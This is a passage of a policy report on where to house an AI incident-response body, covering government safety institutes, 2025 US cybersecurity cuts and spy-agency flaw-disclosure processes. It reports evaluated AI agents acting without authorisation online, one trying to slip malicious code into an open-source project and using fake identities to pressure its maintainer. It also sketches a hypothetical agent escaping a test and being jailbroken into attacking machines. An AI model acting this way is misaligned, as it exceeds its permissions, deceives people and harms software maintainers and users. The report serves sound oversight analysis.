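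In 2026 the institute published two things relevant to dangerous agents. In the first, an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos published within a week of getting access, it warned that the model could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. The warning was useful to defenders, but it was a weak test of the institute's independence because Anthropic had itself judged the model too dangerous to release.

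The second was an account of the institute's own failure. In July, AI agents it was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The worst of them tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The institute's staff had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not been watching it as it worked. They found the behaviour themselves, disclosed it and began changing their testing practices, as Wählisch recounts.

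The disclosure is better evidence of freedom to publish, since it embarrassed the institute and the department above it, but it is a single case. The British institute also has the same weak legal basis as CAISSI, a departmental decision that a minister can reverse. The difference between them in 2026 comes from money, steadier leadership and ministers who have left the British institute alone. A new minister with other views could change the British institute's direction as quickly as Lutnick changed CAISSI's.

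### Germany and the question of ministry control

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create DE-AISI. The government announced on 31 August that the institute would be in Berlin, where it has begun as a small unit drawing on two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, mostly cyberattacks, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) covers safety. Both agencies are also regulators, and BNetzA has just become the centre of Germany's enforcement of the EU's AI Act.

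Pralle and colleagues worry that developers might fear BNetzA would use information they had volunteered to DE-AISI to ask the European Commission to act against them. They suggest that DE-AISI share only general findings that don't identify a developer with the two regulators. This could work for research on model capabilities. It would be much harder for an incident body, because a warning that an agent is attacking a German hospital is of little use to the BSI unless the BSI knows whose agent it is. An incident body would need a legal rule on what the regulator may do with such a warning afterwards.

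The institute's long-term legal form is undecided. Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company wholly owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the state agency that funds high-risk innovation. With the right legislation, the company could pay more than the civil service does and carry part of its money over from one year to the next. SPRIND may carry over 30 per cent of its yearly allocation. On a budget of €60 million, the same rule would let an institute save €18 million from a quiet year for a busy one, a larger reserve than a body funded by dues could easily build.

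The company form doesn't by itself make the institute independent. The government, as sole shareholder, would appoint the executive director, could issue instructions and would have comprehensive rights to information. Pralle and colleagues count this as democratic accountability, but Wählisch warns that findings might come to depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge. He asks for stable funding, open research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient results. The two positions are compatible if the founding documents let ministers set the institute's tasks but not influence its findings. German company law would help, because the company's articles can limit the shareholder's normal right to dismiss a managing director at any time, allowing dismissal only on serious grounds. The government might not accept that limit, however.

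In October 2022 Germany's interior minister used ministerial control over the BSI to remove its president, Arne Schönbohm, after a satirical television programme accused him of being too close to an association with Russian links. The ministry's own inquiry later found no grounds for disciplinary proceedings. The case did not involve a published finding, but the head of a German incident body would remember it when deciding whether to contradict a minister.

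DE-AISI's scope is also disputed. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, wants it to cover only frontier models and national security. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, health care and policing. The narrower scope would suit incident work better, since developers are more likely to confide in a body that has no prospect of becoming a general regulator. But a body that mainly serves the National Security Council may write mostly for ministers. The government has promised only to pass security-relevant findings to business and civil society, and it will decide which findings those are.

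### The case for a government host and the case against

Public accountability is the most obvious argument for hosting an incident body in a government safety institute. Taxpayers fund the institute, so no developer can withhold dues over an unwelcome report, and elected representatives can demand explanations. Members of Congress did this in August when CAISSI's reports stopped, but three months later the AP was still reporting that the centre had no permanent head and published no research.

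Access to secret information is a strong argument for hosting the body in a government institute, because the body may need it to classify an incident. Under the American definition, a control incident must be uninstructed. If an agent breaks into a power company, somebody must find out whether it acted on its own or a foreign state was directing it. The evidence may be held by an intelligence service, which a government institute can ask for it. Such an institute can also test whether a model would help to build a weapon, using data that no private laboratory is allowed to hold.

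Government institutes can also bring rival companies together. CAISI works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Reuters, though all of them cooperate by choice. The British institute also can't compel a company to strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. Wählisch points out that an institute could lose its access if it criticises a developer too forcefully.

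The main objection is political direction, and most of the evidence for it comes from the United States. A presidential administration renamed the centre twice, changed its mission, went through two directors in four months and drew its staff closer to the White House, all without asking Congress. Some of the people the AP cites think being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. They may be right, since $10 million a year is very little for the work. An incident body with a larger budget and less freedom to publish could still triage reports and coordinate a response, but the public would learn less from it.

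A separate objection is that some host departments also promote industry, which would be a problem even if ministers had no wish to interfere. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, and the British department both oversees AI and tries to attract investment in it. Either could be lenient without being told to, for the same reason that state bank examiners were.

A testing institute that hosted an incident body would sometimes have to investigate itself. After the British incident of July 2026, an incident body housed in Britain's institute would have had to judge its own colleagues' decision to give an agent internet access and not monitor it. A milder conflict would arise whenever a model the institute had tested later caused harm, because investigators would have to ask what the tests had missed. Congress took accident investigators out of the Transportation Department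 for a similar reason. A safety institute could still host intake and triage, but someone outside it should investigate incidents that involve its own tests.

### Two proposals for the United States

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has published two plans that would build on NIST. One of them, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), proposes a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports. Companies, researchers, employees and the public could all submit reports, and could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The hub would accept reports of hazards as well as actual harms, including near misses in laboratories. Croxton and colleagues estimate that it would cost $10–25 million a year, and even the lower figure equals CAISI's whole present allocation.

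They chose NIST because it does not enforce rules and works closely with industry, and they compare its role with NASA's in running the confidential reporting system for pilots. The comparison was reasonable in 2024 but has weakened. NASA doesn't answer to the department that licenses pilots, whereas NIST answers to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds for nearly three weeks, until Lutnick lifted the ban. A developer reporting to NIST would therefore be reporting to part of the department that had just decided whether a competitor could sell its product.

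The protection for reports is also weaker than what the FAA gives pilots. Croxton and colleagues would let the hub share incidents with the Justice Department and the FTC, with "steps" to minimise retribution against firms that came forward voluntarily. They don't say what the steps would be, and a promise this vague could lead firms to stop reporting.

The proposal for a government hub rejected CISA as an alternative host because it lacked expertise in harms such as algorithmic discrimination or chemical and biological weapons. The incidents of 2026 have mostly been break-ins by AI agents, which fall within CISA's expertise, though the agency has since lost many of its staff. The proposal's best reason for preferring a government hub to existing incident databases is that a statute would make the hub permanent, while the databases depend on the support of the organisations that run them.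 But unless the statute also specified who may delay the hub's findings, the commerce secretary would still control them.

The more ambitious plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would turn the centre into a much larger one called CAISI+. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, about seven to fifteen times the current budget. It would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff and build a computing facility secure enough to protect developers' model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft by foreign states.

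The plan's clearest advantage for incident work is speed, which no university centre could match. The director would become the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and convene emergency sessions of the council's committees. The Federation also wants the White House to examine whether the centre needs an incident reporting system and subpoena powers like the NTSB's. Such powers would address a weakness shared by CAISI and the British institute, which see only what companies choose to show them.

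However, a principal adviser to the president keeps confidences and needs the White House's trust to stay useful, while an independent investigator may have to publish that a government decision contributed to an incident. The plan would in effect write into law the closeness to the White House that worried the AP's sources. It provides for yearly reports to Congress on the centre's performance and a review after three years by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. But it has no rule on publishing incident findings and does not protect the director from dismissal, so the Commerce Department could have removed Burns just as quickly under it.

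The proposed five-year authorisation would give the centre a legal footing, as would the bipartisan bills that the Federation mentions, which members had already introduced in both chambers. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still decide each year how much to provide unless it also passed the multi-year appropriation that the Federation recommends. If the money fell short, the Federation suggests raising some through a NIST foundation and sharing some costs with technology companies. This might be tolerable for model testing, but for incident investigations it would bring developers back as payers, and the centre would be most tempted to ask them for money in years when Congress had cut its budget.

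## How executive-branch security bodies lost money and mandates in 2025

In 2025, the administration that redirected CAISI went further with four cybersecurity bodies that do work similar to AI incident response. CISA, which protects civilian government networks, lost about a third of its staff. The CVE catalogue of software flaws came within hours of losing its contract. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), through which state and local governments exchange warnings, lost its federal funding. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), which investigated major hacks, lost all its members in a day.

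Officials have five main levers over such bodies, and some work much faster than others.

| Lever | Who holds it | Notice | What Congress can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual appropriation | Congress, on the president's request | Months | Refuse the cut |
| Renewal of a contract or grant | The agency that awarded it | The end date is known in advance, but the decision may come on the last day | Give the programme its own budget line, or require the agency to fund it |
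| Dismissal of staff | The agency or its department, within civil service rules | Almost none for recent hires; usually 60 days for layoffs | Ban layoffs in a spending law |
| Ending an advisory board | Whoever appoints the members | None | Create the board by statute, with fixed terms |
| Reassignment by order | The department head or the president | Sometimes only days | Require notice, or forbid spending on the transfers |

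### CISA's budget and staff

A budget cut takes longest because both chambers of Congress must pass it and the president must sign it. The president first sends a request, which the appropriations committees rewrite. For the 2026 financial year, Trump asked Congress to reduce CISA from 3,732 funded positions to 2,649 and to cut its $2.9 billion budget by nearly $500 million, or about a sixth, according to Federal News Network (2025). The House Appropriations Committee proposed a cut of only about $135 million. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the administration asked for a cut of up to $707 million for the following year.

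A president can also try to withhold money that Congress has provided. A 1974 law lets him propose cancelling money and hold it for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. In August 2025 Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before the 45 days ran out. The Supreme Court let him withhold most of it while a lawsuit over the money continued.

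CISA's staff shrank in 2025 without a vote in Congress. In February the Department of Homeland Security dismissed about 130 of the agency's probationary employees, who were new to their posts and had few rights of appeal. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* notes that they included members of the red team, which breaks into networks to find their weaknesses. A federal court ordered the government to reinstate them, and CISA put them on paid leave. Far more people left by accepting buyouts or deferred resignations, so there were no dismissals for a court to reverse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) counts nearly 1,000 of these departures and reports that by the end of May nearly all the senior leaders had resigned or announced that they would. The president's budget request would have cut 1,083 positions,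 and CISA lost almost that many people before Congress had settled the year's budget.

The Department of Homeland Security began laying off CISA employees during the government shutdown of October 2025. The law that ended the shutdown in November cancelled layoffs begun during it across the government and barred new ones until the end of January.

Reassignments are harder for Congress to see than budget cuts, because the budget may still show a funded incident response post when the person who held it now works on deportations. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that the Department of Homeland Security was moving CISA employees to its immigration and border agencies, and that those who refused risked losing their jobs.

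CISA kept issuing warnings, but Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* reports that many state and local officials no longer know how far they can rely on the agency, though CISA says it is in regular contact with them. Three senior House Democrats introduced a bill in September 2026 that would order an assessment of CISA's workforce like those the armed services carry out, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026). Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that senators questioned Trump's nominee to head CISA about the proposed cuts in November, and that Democrats will control Congress from January.

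The cuts to CISA may have been a delayed punishment for calling the 2020 presidential election the most secure in American history. Trump dismissed the agency's director, Chris Krebs, after it made that statement in November 2020. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that he still associates the agency with Krebs and that claim. The evidence for this motive is thin, since the administration was cutting many agencies at once. If it is right, the punishment came more than four years after the statement, and a five-year grant might not have been long enough for Trump's anger to fade.

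### The CVE contract

MITRE, a non-profit, has run CVE since 1999 with federal money. It does this work through a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), as CERT/CC does, but the long-term agreement protects only the centre. Each task has its own order, with an end date and options to extend. If the agency doesn't exercise an option in time, whether deliberately or not, the work stops.

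On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme would end the next day. In its letter, as relayed by Tweakers' *Beheer van CVE-bugs komt in gevaar door verlopen contract met Mitre Corporation*, MITRE predicted harm to vulnerability databases, incident response and critical infrastructure. CISA then exercised an option that kept the programme going for 11 months, according to Engadget's *Database for cybersecurity vulnerabilities secures last-minute government funding*. The agency later blamed contract administration and denied that money had been short. Outsiders could not check this, because until the last day a delay in renewing the contract looks the same as a plan to close the programme.

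The service never stopped, but some users began planning for a catalogue that didn't depend on the US government. Members of CVE's board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, that would seek money from several sources. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre launched GCVE, which lets many organisations issue identification numbers for software flaws without a central office. VulnCheck, a security company authorised to issue CVE numbers, reserved 1,000 of them in case the supply ran out. The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database in May, which a 2022 directive had already required.

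These plans could leave one flaw with several numbers, which CVE exists to prevent. In response, Andersen, who headed CISA's cybersecurity division, argued in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* that the agency should lead the programme. SecurityWeek reports that CISA also opposed taking it private.

CISA has since said that it will keep funding MITRE beyond the 11 months, but the CVE board, which oversees the catalogue, admitted that it could not see the new contract, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. The board therefore can't tell when the money next runs out. Output has not suffered. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the programme had published more than 67,000 flaws in 2026 by 18 September, with 96,000 forecast by December.

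As early as 2018, a House committee recommended that DHS replace the CVE programme's contract funding with a dedicated budget line (Edwards, 2018, *House Panel Asks DHS, Mitre to Perform Biennial Reviews*). In 2026, lawmakers planned an amendment to the annual defence bill that would write CISA's role in the programme into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). According to runZero, a security company, the amendment would create a formal board and make CISA the programme's operating authority rather than only its sponsor. That would make a lapse less likely, but it would also tie CVE more closely to the agency that nearly let it lapse. CISA officials have warned against rules that would limit the programme's ability to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

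### The Multi-State ISAC

The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs MS-ISAC. Federal funding, which began in 2005, let MS-ISAC offer free membership to state and local governments. CISA provided the money through a cooperative agreement, a kind of grant in which the agency shares in the work. CISA cut $10 million in March 2025, and CBN put the remainder at about $27 million, due to expire on 30 September. The government called MS-ISAC redundant with other federal programmes, according to Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*.

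Six months' notice was long by the standards of 2025, and the Center for Internet Security spent more than $1 million a month of its own money to keep services running in the meantime, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cuts Federal Funding for MS-ISAC Cybersecurity Program*. But some states had already passed their budgets for the year when MS-ISAC began to charge.

MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories, on the day its federal funding ended. Cybersecurity Dive found that by mid-June 2026 membership had fallen 70 per cent to 5,618, with only 21 states and two territories remaining. Fifteen of those states also pay for their local governments, which adds 2,895 organisations, more than half the total. These states have therefore taken over the federal government's role as funder, but some may stop paying. Connecticut found the money but is not sure it can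 continue.

Washington State ended its membership because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost their shared view of threats. Kentucky left because it judged membership poor value for money. Some of the fall in membership therefore reflects members who had never valued the service enough to pay for it. Small places had less choice. Of the 1,592 members with yearly budgets below $25 million, 254 receive free or discounted membership.

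The flow of data held up much better than membership. Before federal funding ended, MS-ISAC had more than 1,100 intrusion sensors on government networks, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*. The federal government paid for only about 200 of them, and members had bought the rest. Afterwards MS-ISAC still had nearly 1,100. Its chief executive, John Gilligan, told Cybersecurity Dive that the threat information was as good as before. He was trying to win paying members at the time, but the sensor count supports his claim. His staff is smaller, and new members now get an automated tour instead of a welcome from an employee. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would require the government to resume funding.

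### The Cyber Safety Review Board

A 2021 executive order created the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), whose members came from government and industry and held other jobs. It had no power to demand documents. In 2023 the Biden administration asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena powers, but Congress did not act. The board still published unwelcome findings, including a 2024 conclusion that Microsoft, one of the government's largest suppliers, had an inadequate security culture.

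On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* notes that the memo did not name the CSRB, so there is no evidence that anyone was targeting it. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies. Gizmodo reported that the department told departing members they could reapply. The executive order establishing the board remained in force, but without members the board could not continue its investigation, and it never published a report on the intrusions.

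Gary Peters (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, asked the new secretary to reinstate the members or appoint qualified replacements. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a Columbia University computer scientist who had worked with two of the committees predicted that their successors would tell the department what it wanted to hear. The dismissed members mostly kept quiet. In September 2026 Warner and Senator Ted Cruz proposed a group of officials and companies to write voluntary security practices for telecoms firms (Starks, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, 2026). Those practices might prevent some future break-ins, but they would not replace an independent account of what went wrong in this one.

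### Which protections held

Having several payers protected MS-ISAC's data, because members owned most of the sensors, but it did not protect members whose free access depended on a single payer. An AI incident body would probably face the same problem. If a government withdrew its funding, developers and large cloud companies could keep the body running, but the hospitals and local authorities that an escaped agent might reach would be the first to lose their warnings.

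The Center for Internet Security kept MS-ISAC running for a time with its own money, but that money could not permanently replace the federal payments. A reserve would give similar temporary support to any body that depends on one large grant.

A statute kept CISA in existence but did not prevent it from losing staff. Peters's letter shows the same weakness in advisory boards. It lists 35 committees, 20 of them created by statute, including CISA's own advisory committee. All of them lost their members on the same day as the CSRB. If a law only requires a board to exist, the executive can still remove all its members. To protect an AI incident body, a law would also have to fix members' terms, limit the grounds for removal and set a deadline for filling vacancies. Even limits on removal may not hold, given the removal of the NTSB's vice chair.

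Copies of CVE's published records were available on GitHub, so a lapse would not have erased the catalogue. Hundreds of companies and agencies around the world can also number flaws in their own products, and they could have used the numbers they had already reserved until those ran out. The CSRB had no comparable backup for its unfinished Salt Typhoon inquiry. An AI incident body can't post confidential reports on a public site, but it could deposit copies, with names removed, at an institution that answers to someone else, such as a university or a foreign safety institute.

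CVE also had users who would have noticed within a day if it had stopped, and its contract was extended within a day of MITRE's warning. CISA described a clerical delay, so the extension may have been coming anyway. The CSRB published three reports in three years, and hardly anyone needed the next one by a set date. People would probably defend a body that sends warnings every week sooner than one that only publishes investigations, which is a practical reason to give both tasks to one body.

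## Hosts inside intelligence agencies and the choice to fix or exploit a flaw

An intelligence agency might seem a safer host for an AI incident response body than the civilian programmes that lost staff, contracts and members in 2025, because governments seldom underfund the agencies that brief them every morning. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already house their national response centres for ordinary cyberattacks inside signals intelligence agencies, which intercept foreign communications and break into foreign computers. But such an agency also has a use for the software flaws that a response centre wants fixed, so somebody has to decide whether to fix or exploit them.

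### Response centres run by spy agencies

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and absorbed a small response team from the Cabinet Office. Canada and Australia merged civilian response teams into their own signals agencies in 2018. New Zealand did the same in 2023 with CERT NZ, which took reports from the public and had been part of the business ministry.

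The most obvious reason to host an incident response body inside an intelligence agency is skill. People who can break into a network are also good at finding intruders, and a small country would struggle to staff two separate teams. An intelligence agency also knows about attacks the victims haven't noticed. If GCHQ intercepts a foreign group's messages about a hospital's network, staff at the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, can phone the hospital the same day, because GCHQ can decide how much of the intercept to reveal. A civilian centre would first have to learn that the intercept existed and then ask to use it.

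The secrecy that protects these centres also makes them hard to check. Britain's Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover GCHQ, so nobody can use it to find out what the NCSC did with a report. Foreign companies with an escaped AI agent in their systems might also hesitate to send the NCSC their network logs, because documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that GCHQ had hacked Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company.

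Domestic companies tend to worry more about regulators and lawsuits. In 2021 Rachel Noble, who then ran the Australian Signals Directorate, told a parliamentary committee about a well-known company whose lawyers had spent about a week negotiating over basic data after an attack. Attackers got in again three months later. Australia responded in 2024 with a law that generally stops regulators from using what a company tells the directorate during an incident to seek civil penalties against it. In Britain, the NCSC has promised not to pass details of an incident to the data protection regulator without the victim's consent. An intelligence agency can resemble NASA's reporting system for pilots in that neither fines nor licenses the people who report to it.

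Germany assigns fixing flaws and exploiting them to separate agencies. The BSI, its information security office, grew out of the foreign intelligence service's cipher branch but has been a civilian agency under the interior ministry since 1991. The same ministry oversees the federal criminal police, who plant surveillance software on suspects' devices. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik reported from internal documents that the BSI had worked on that software while publicly denying any cooperation. In 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the law must regulate how the authorities weigh using an unknown flaw against the public's need to have it fixed. Separating the agencies therefore doesn't resolve the conflict between fixing and exploiting flaws if one minister oversees both.

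Denmark opened its Centre for Cyber Security in 2012 inside the Defence Intelligence Service, the military agency that spies abroad. Critics objected that companies would be slow to confide in it. In 2021 the broadcaster DR reported that the service's partnership with the American National Security Agency (NSA) had let the NSA spy on politicians in neighbouring countries through Danish cables. In August 2024 the government announced that the centre would move to a new ministry for civil preparedness. It said the purpose was to gather its preparedness work in one place, so the move doesn't prove that companies had stopped reporting incidents.

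### The American equities process

The United States has a civilian defender, CISA, but government agencies still find flaws that they would like to exploit. They decide what to do with these flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" are the interests each agency has at stake. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says that the government wrote the rules in 2010 and kept their existence classified until 2014. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that in the early years only the NSA reviewed its flaws, and that it did so without other agencies, although the rules required it to involve them.

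The Trump administration published a new charter in November 2017, after a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked the NSA's attack tools (Dark Reading, 2017). Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret, saying agencies need them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017).

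The charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter excludes problems such as badly configured devices, the misuse of a product's intended features, and products designed without security.

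An Equities Review Board makes the decisions. Its members come from the budget office, the office of the director of national intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA is part of the Defense Department's delegation and supplies the secretariat. An official of the National Security Council directs the process. The Defense and Justice departments include both people who want to keep flaws and people who want to fix them. Nobody on the board represents software companies or the public.

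| Step | Time limit |
| --- | --- |
| The agency that found the flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it | As soon as practicable |
| The secretariat notifies the other agencies | 1 business day |
| Agencies declare their interests and agree or object | 5 business days |
| If any agency objects, experts try to reach agreement | 7 business days |
| The board decides by consensus or, failing that, by vote | Monthly meetings, or sooner if needed |
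| If the decision is to disclose, the agency tells the vendor | 7 business days |
| If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again | Yearly, or within 1 business day of news that others are exploiting it |

The fixed steps add up to 20 business days, and a disputed flaw may also wait up to a month for the next meeting, so the vendor might hear about it two months after the agency did.

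The board weighs four sets of questions. The defensive ones cover how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely hostile groups are to find or acquire the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The second set covers how much intelligence or evidence the flaw would yield and whether there is another way to get it. The other two cover possible damage to relations with companies and with foreign governments if they learned that the United States had known about the flaw. The charter assigns no weights to these questions. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even vendors struggle to gauge the risk, because they don't know who has built their code into medical devices or banking machines.

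The board can also compromise, for example by telling only selected organisations, limiting how agencies use the flaw, or tipping off the vendor indirectly. An agency can contest the decision, and the dispute then goes up through the National Security Council's committees.

Several kinds of flaw never reach the board. Agencies don't have to submit flaws that they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government on similar terms, though they must tell the other members how many they left out. The charter also exempts flaws from outside researchers or incident response that the government intends to disclose quickly. Under this last exemption, an AI incident response body could report flaws straight to vendors without asking the NSA, but only if its own rules made quick disclosure the purpose of collecting them.

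The government has published very little about the results. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that 39 flaws were disclosed to vendors or the public in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 had been kept secret by the board in earlier years. The appendix doesn't give the number kept secret in 2023, and the intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 were later patched. Congress had asked for unclassified figures going back to 2018, but Zero Day found that only the 2023 figures were public.

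Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws they reviewed. If that held for new submissions in 2023, the 29 disclosures would imply about 32 submissions, with three flaws kept. But that year the board also released ten flaws kept from earlier years, more than it would keep in three years at that rate. Earlier boards must therefore have kept more than three flaws a year or held some for a long time. These figures exclude flaws covered by non-disclosure agreements.

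Congress has written only the reporting requirement into law, so a president can change the rest of the process. Jason Healey, a former strategist at CISA, told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies would keep flaws secret unless they had a reason to disclose them.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA program that exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It could run code on another computer without a password or a mistake by the user. The *Washington Post* reported in 2017, citing former officials, that the NSA had used it for more than five years and had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

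The defensive case for disclosure was about as strong as it could be, because offices and hospitals worldwide ran the vulnerable software and one infected machine could infect others. The flaw was also very valuable for intelligence. It isn't public whether the board ever considered it. If the NSA began using the flaw in 2012 or earlier, it made the original decision in the years when, by Daniel's account, it was reviewing the flaws it held alone.

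The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool 31 days later. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch, a program called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and the British government later estimated that it cost the health service £92 million. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea.

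Earlier disclosure would have given WannaCry's victims five years, rather than 59 days, to update or replace their machines. It would not have saved everyone, because many victims had ignored the patch for two months and some ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported.

Theft also complicates the board's reasoning. The board weighs flaws one at a time, and the chance of an outsider discovering any particular one may be small, but a thief who got into the agency could take the whole collection. An AI incident body that stored ways of breaking every developer's safeguards would face the same risk, whichever institution hosted it.

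### The British process

GCHQ published its own procedure in November 2018, and it also presumes that the government will disclose a flaw. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, first considers how each flaw could be fixed, how much the agencies need it and how much damage it could do if others used it. If the experts can't agree, the case goes to an Equity Board, usually chaired by someone from the NCSC. The NCSC's chief executive leads the committee that oversees the process and can take a decision to the director of GCHQ, who can refer it to the foreign secretary. At least once a year, the experts review the flaws they have kept secret. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a judge, provides outside oversight.

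So the defenders have more formal influence in Britain than in the United States, although they work for the same director as the attackers. The British procedure includes no commitment to publish yearly figures, so outsiders can judge it only by the flaws that become public. In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have let malware spread from machine to machine as EternalBlue did, and credited the NCSC with reporting it. In January 2020 the NSA took public credit for reporting another serious Windows flaw. Both cases show that intelligence agencies sometimes give up valuable flaws, but outsiders can't compare these with the flaws the agencies kept.

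### When AI models find flaws in bulk

The charter dates from a time when finding a serious flaw took skilled people weeks or months. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google found monthly disclosures of flaws in all software rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that AI had probably discovered let an attacker run their own code on the target machine, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Google's researchers attribute much of this difference to where people point the AI tools, but flaws that let an attacker run code are the most useful to a spy agency.

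Faster discovery weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret. A 2017 study by the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders independently found about 5.7 per cent of a stock of secret flaws each year. Harvard researchers put the rate for ordinary software at 15 to 20 per cent. At 5.7 per cent, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within five years is about 25 per cent (1 − 0.943⁵). At 20 per cent, it is 67 per cent. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 per cent, which is a guess, the five-year figure would be 97 per cent, and outsiders would have found half the flaws before the board's first yearly review.

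Disclosure has also become riskier because attackers study the patches. Google found that attackers were using one flaw, discovered by an AI research agent, within four days of its publication. But such cases are not yet the norm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports a VulnCheck count in which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, roughly the same share as for other flaws.

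The board would also have more flaws to review. According to the same count, Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with its Mythos model, and 126 of them had become published CVE entries. If a government agency got 23,000 findings from a model in a year and one in a hundred needed a decision, a board that met monthly would have about 19 to consider at each meeting. In 2023 the board disclosed three or four flaws a month.

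Michael Daniel argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process for retaining flaws must change because a wave of them is coming. The latest public version of its charter still dates from 2017, and changes have been made outside it instead, including Gold Eagle, the federal flaw-sharing programme. Experts quoted in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought Gold Eagle's promises overblown but expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first.

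Developers now make some of these choices themselves. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Glasswing as an attempt to build a private vulnerabilities equities process. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser and a guest in that discussion, advises Anthropic. A company that finds thousands of flaws has to decide whom to tell first and how long to wait before telling others, and it can do so without a charter, a vote or a yearly report to Congress.

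### What a host could do with an incident report

An AI incident report can contain more than a software flaw. Suppose a developer reports that its agent escaped from a test through a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The report also describes a jailbreak, wording that made the model stop refusing to write attack code, and records that the model then attacked other machines expertly without help. Different hosts would have different reasons and opportunities to use these facts.

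| Host | The software flaw | The jailbreak | The attack capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signals intelligence agency | Tells the vendor, or tries to keep it through the equities process | Could warn developers, or keep it without any review | Warns defenders privately; may want the model for its own operations |
| Government safety institute | Passes it to the vendor or the civilian cyber agency | Tests it on rival models and warns their developers | Publishes an assessment if its department allows |
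| University centre under contract | Tells the vendor and sets a publication date; the sponsor may see it early | Checks other companies' products | Publishes, unless the sponsor classifies part of the evidence |
| Industry association | Warns its members, who may be the vendors | Shares it among members | Has little reason to publicise it |
| Supervised self-regulator | Tells the vendor and its supervising agency | Could require every member to test for it | Could set rules for handling such models |

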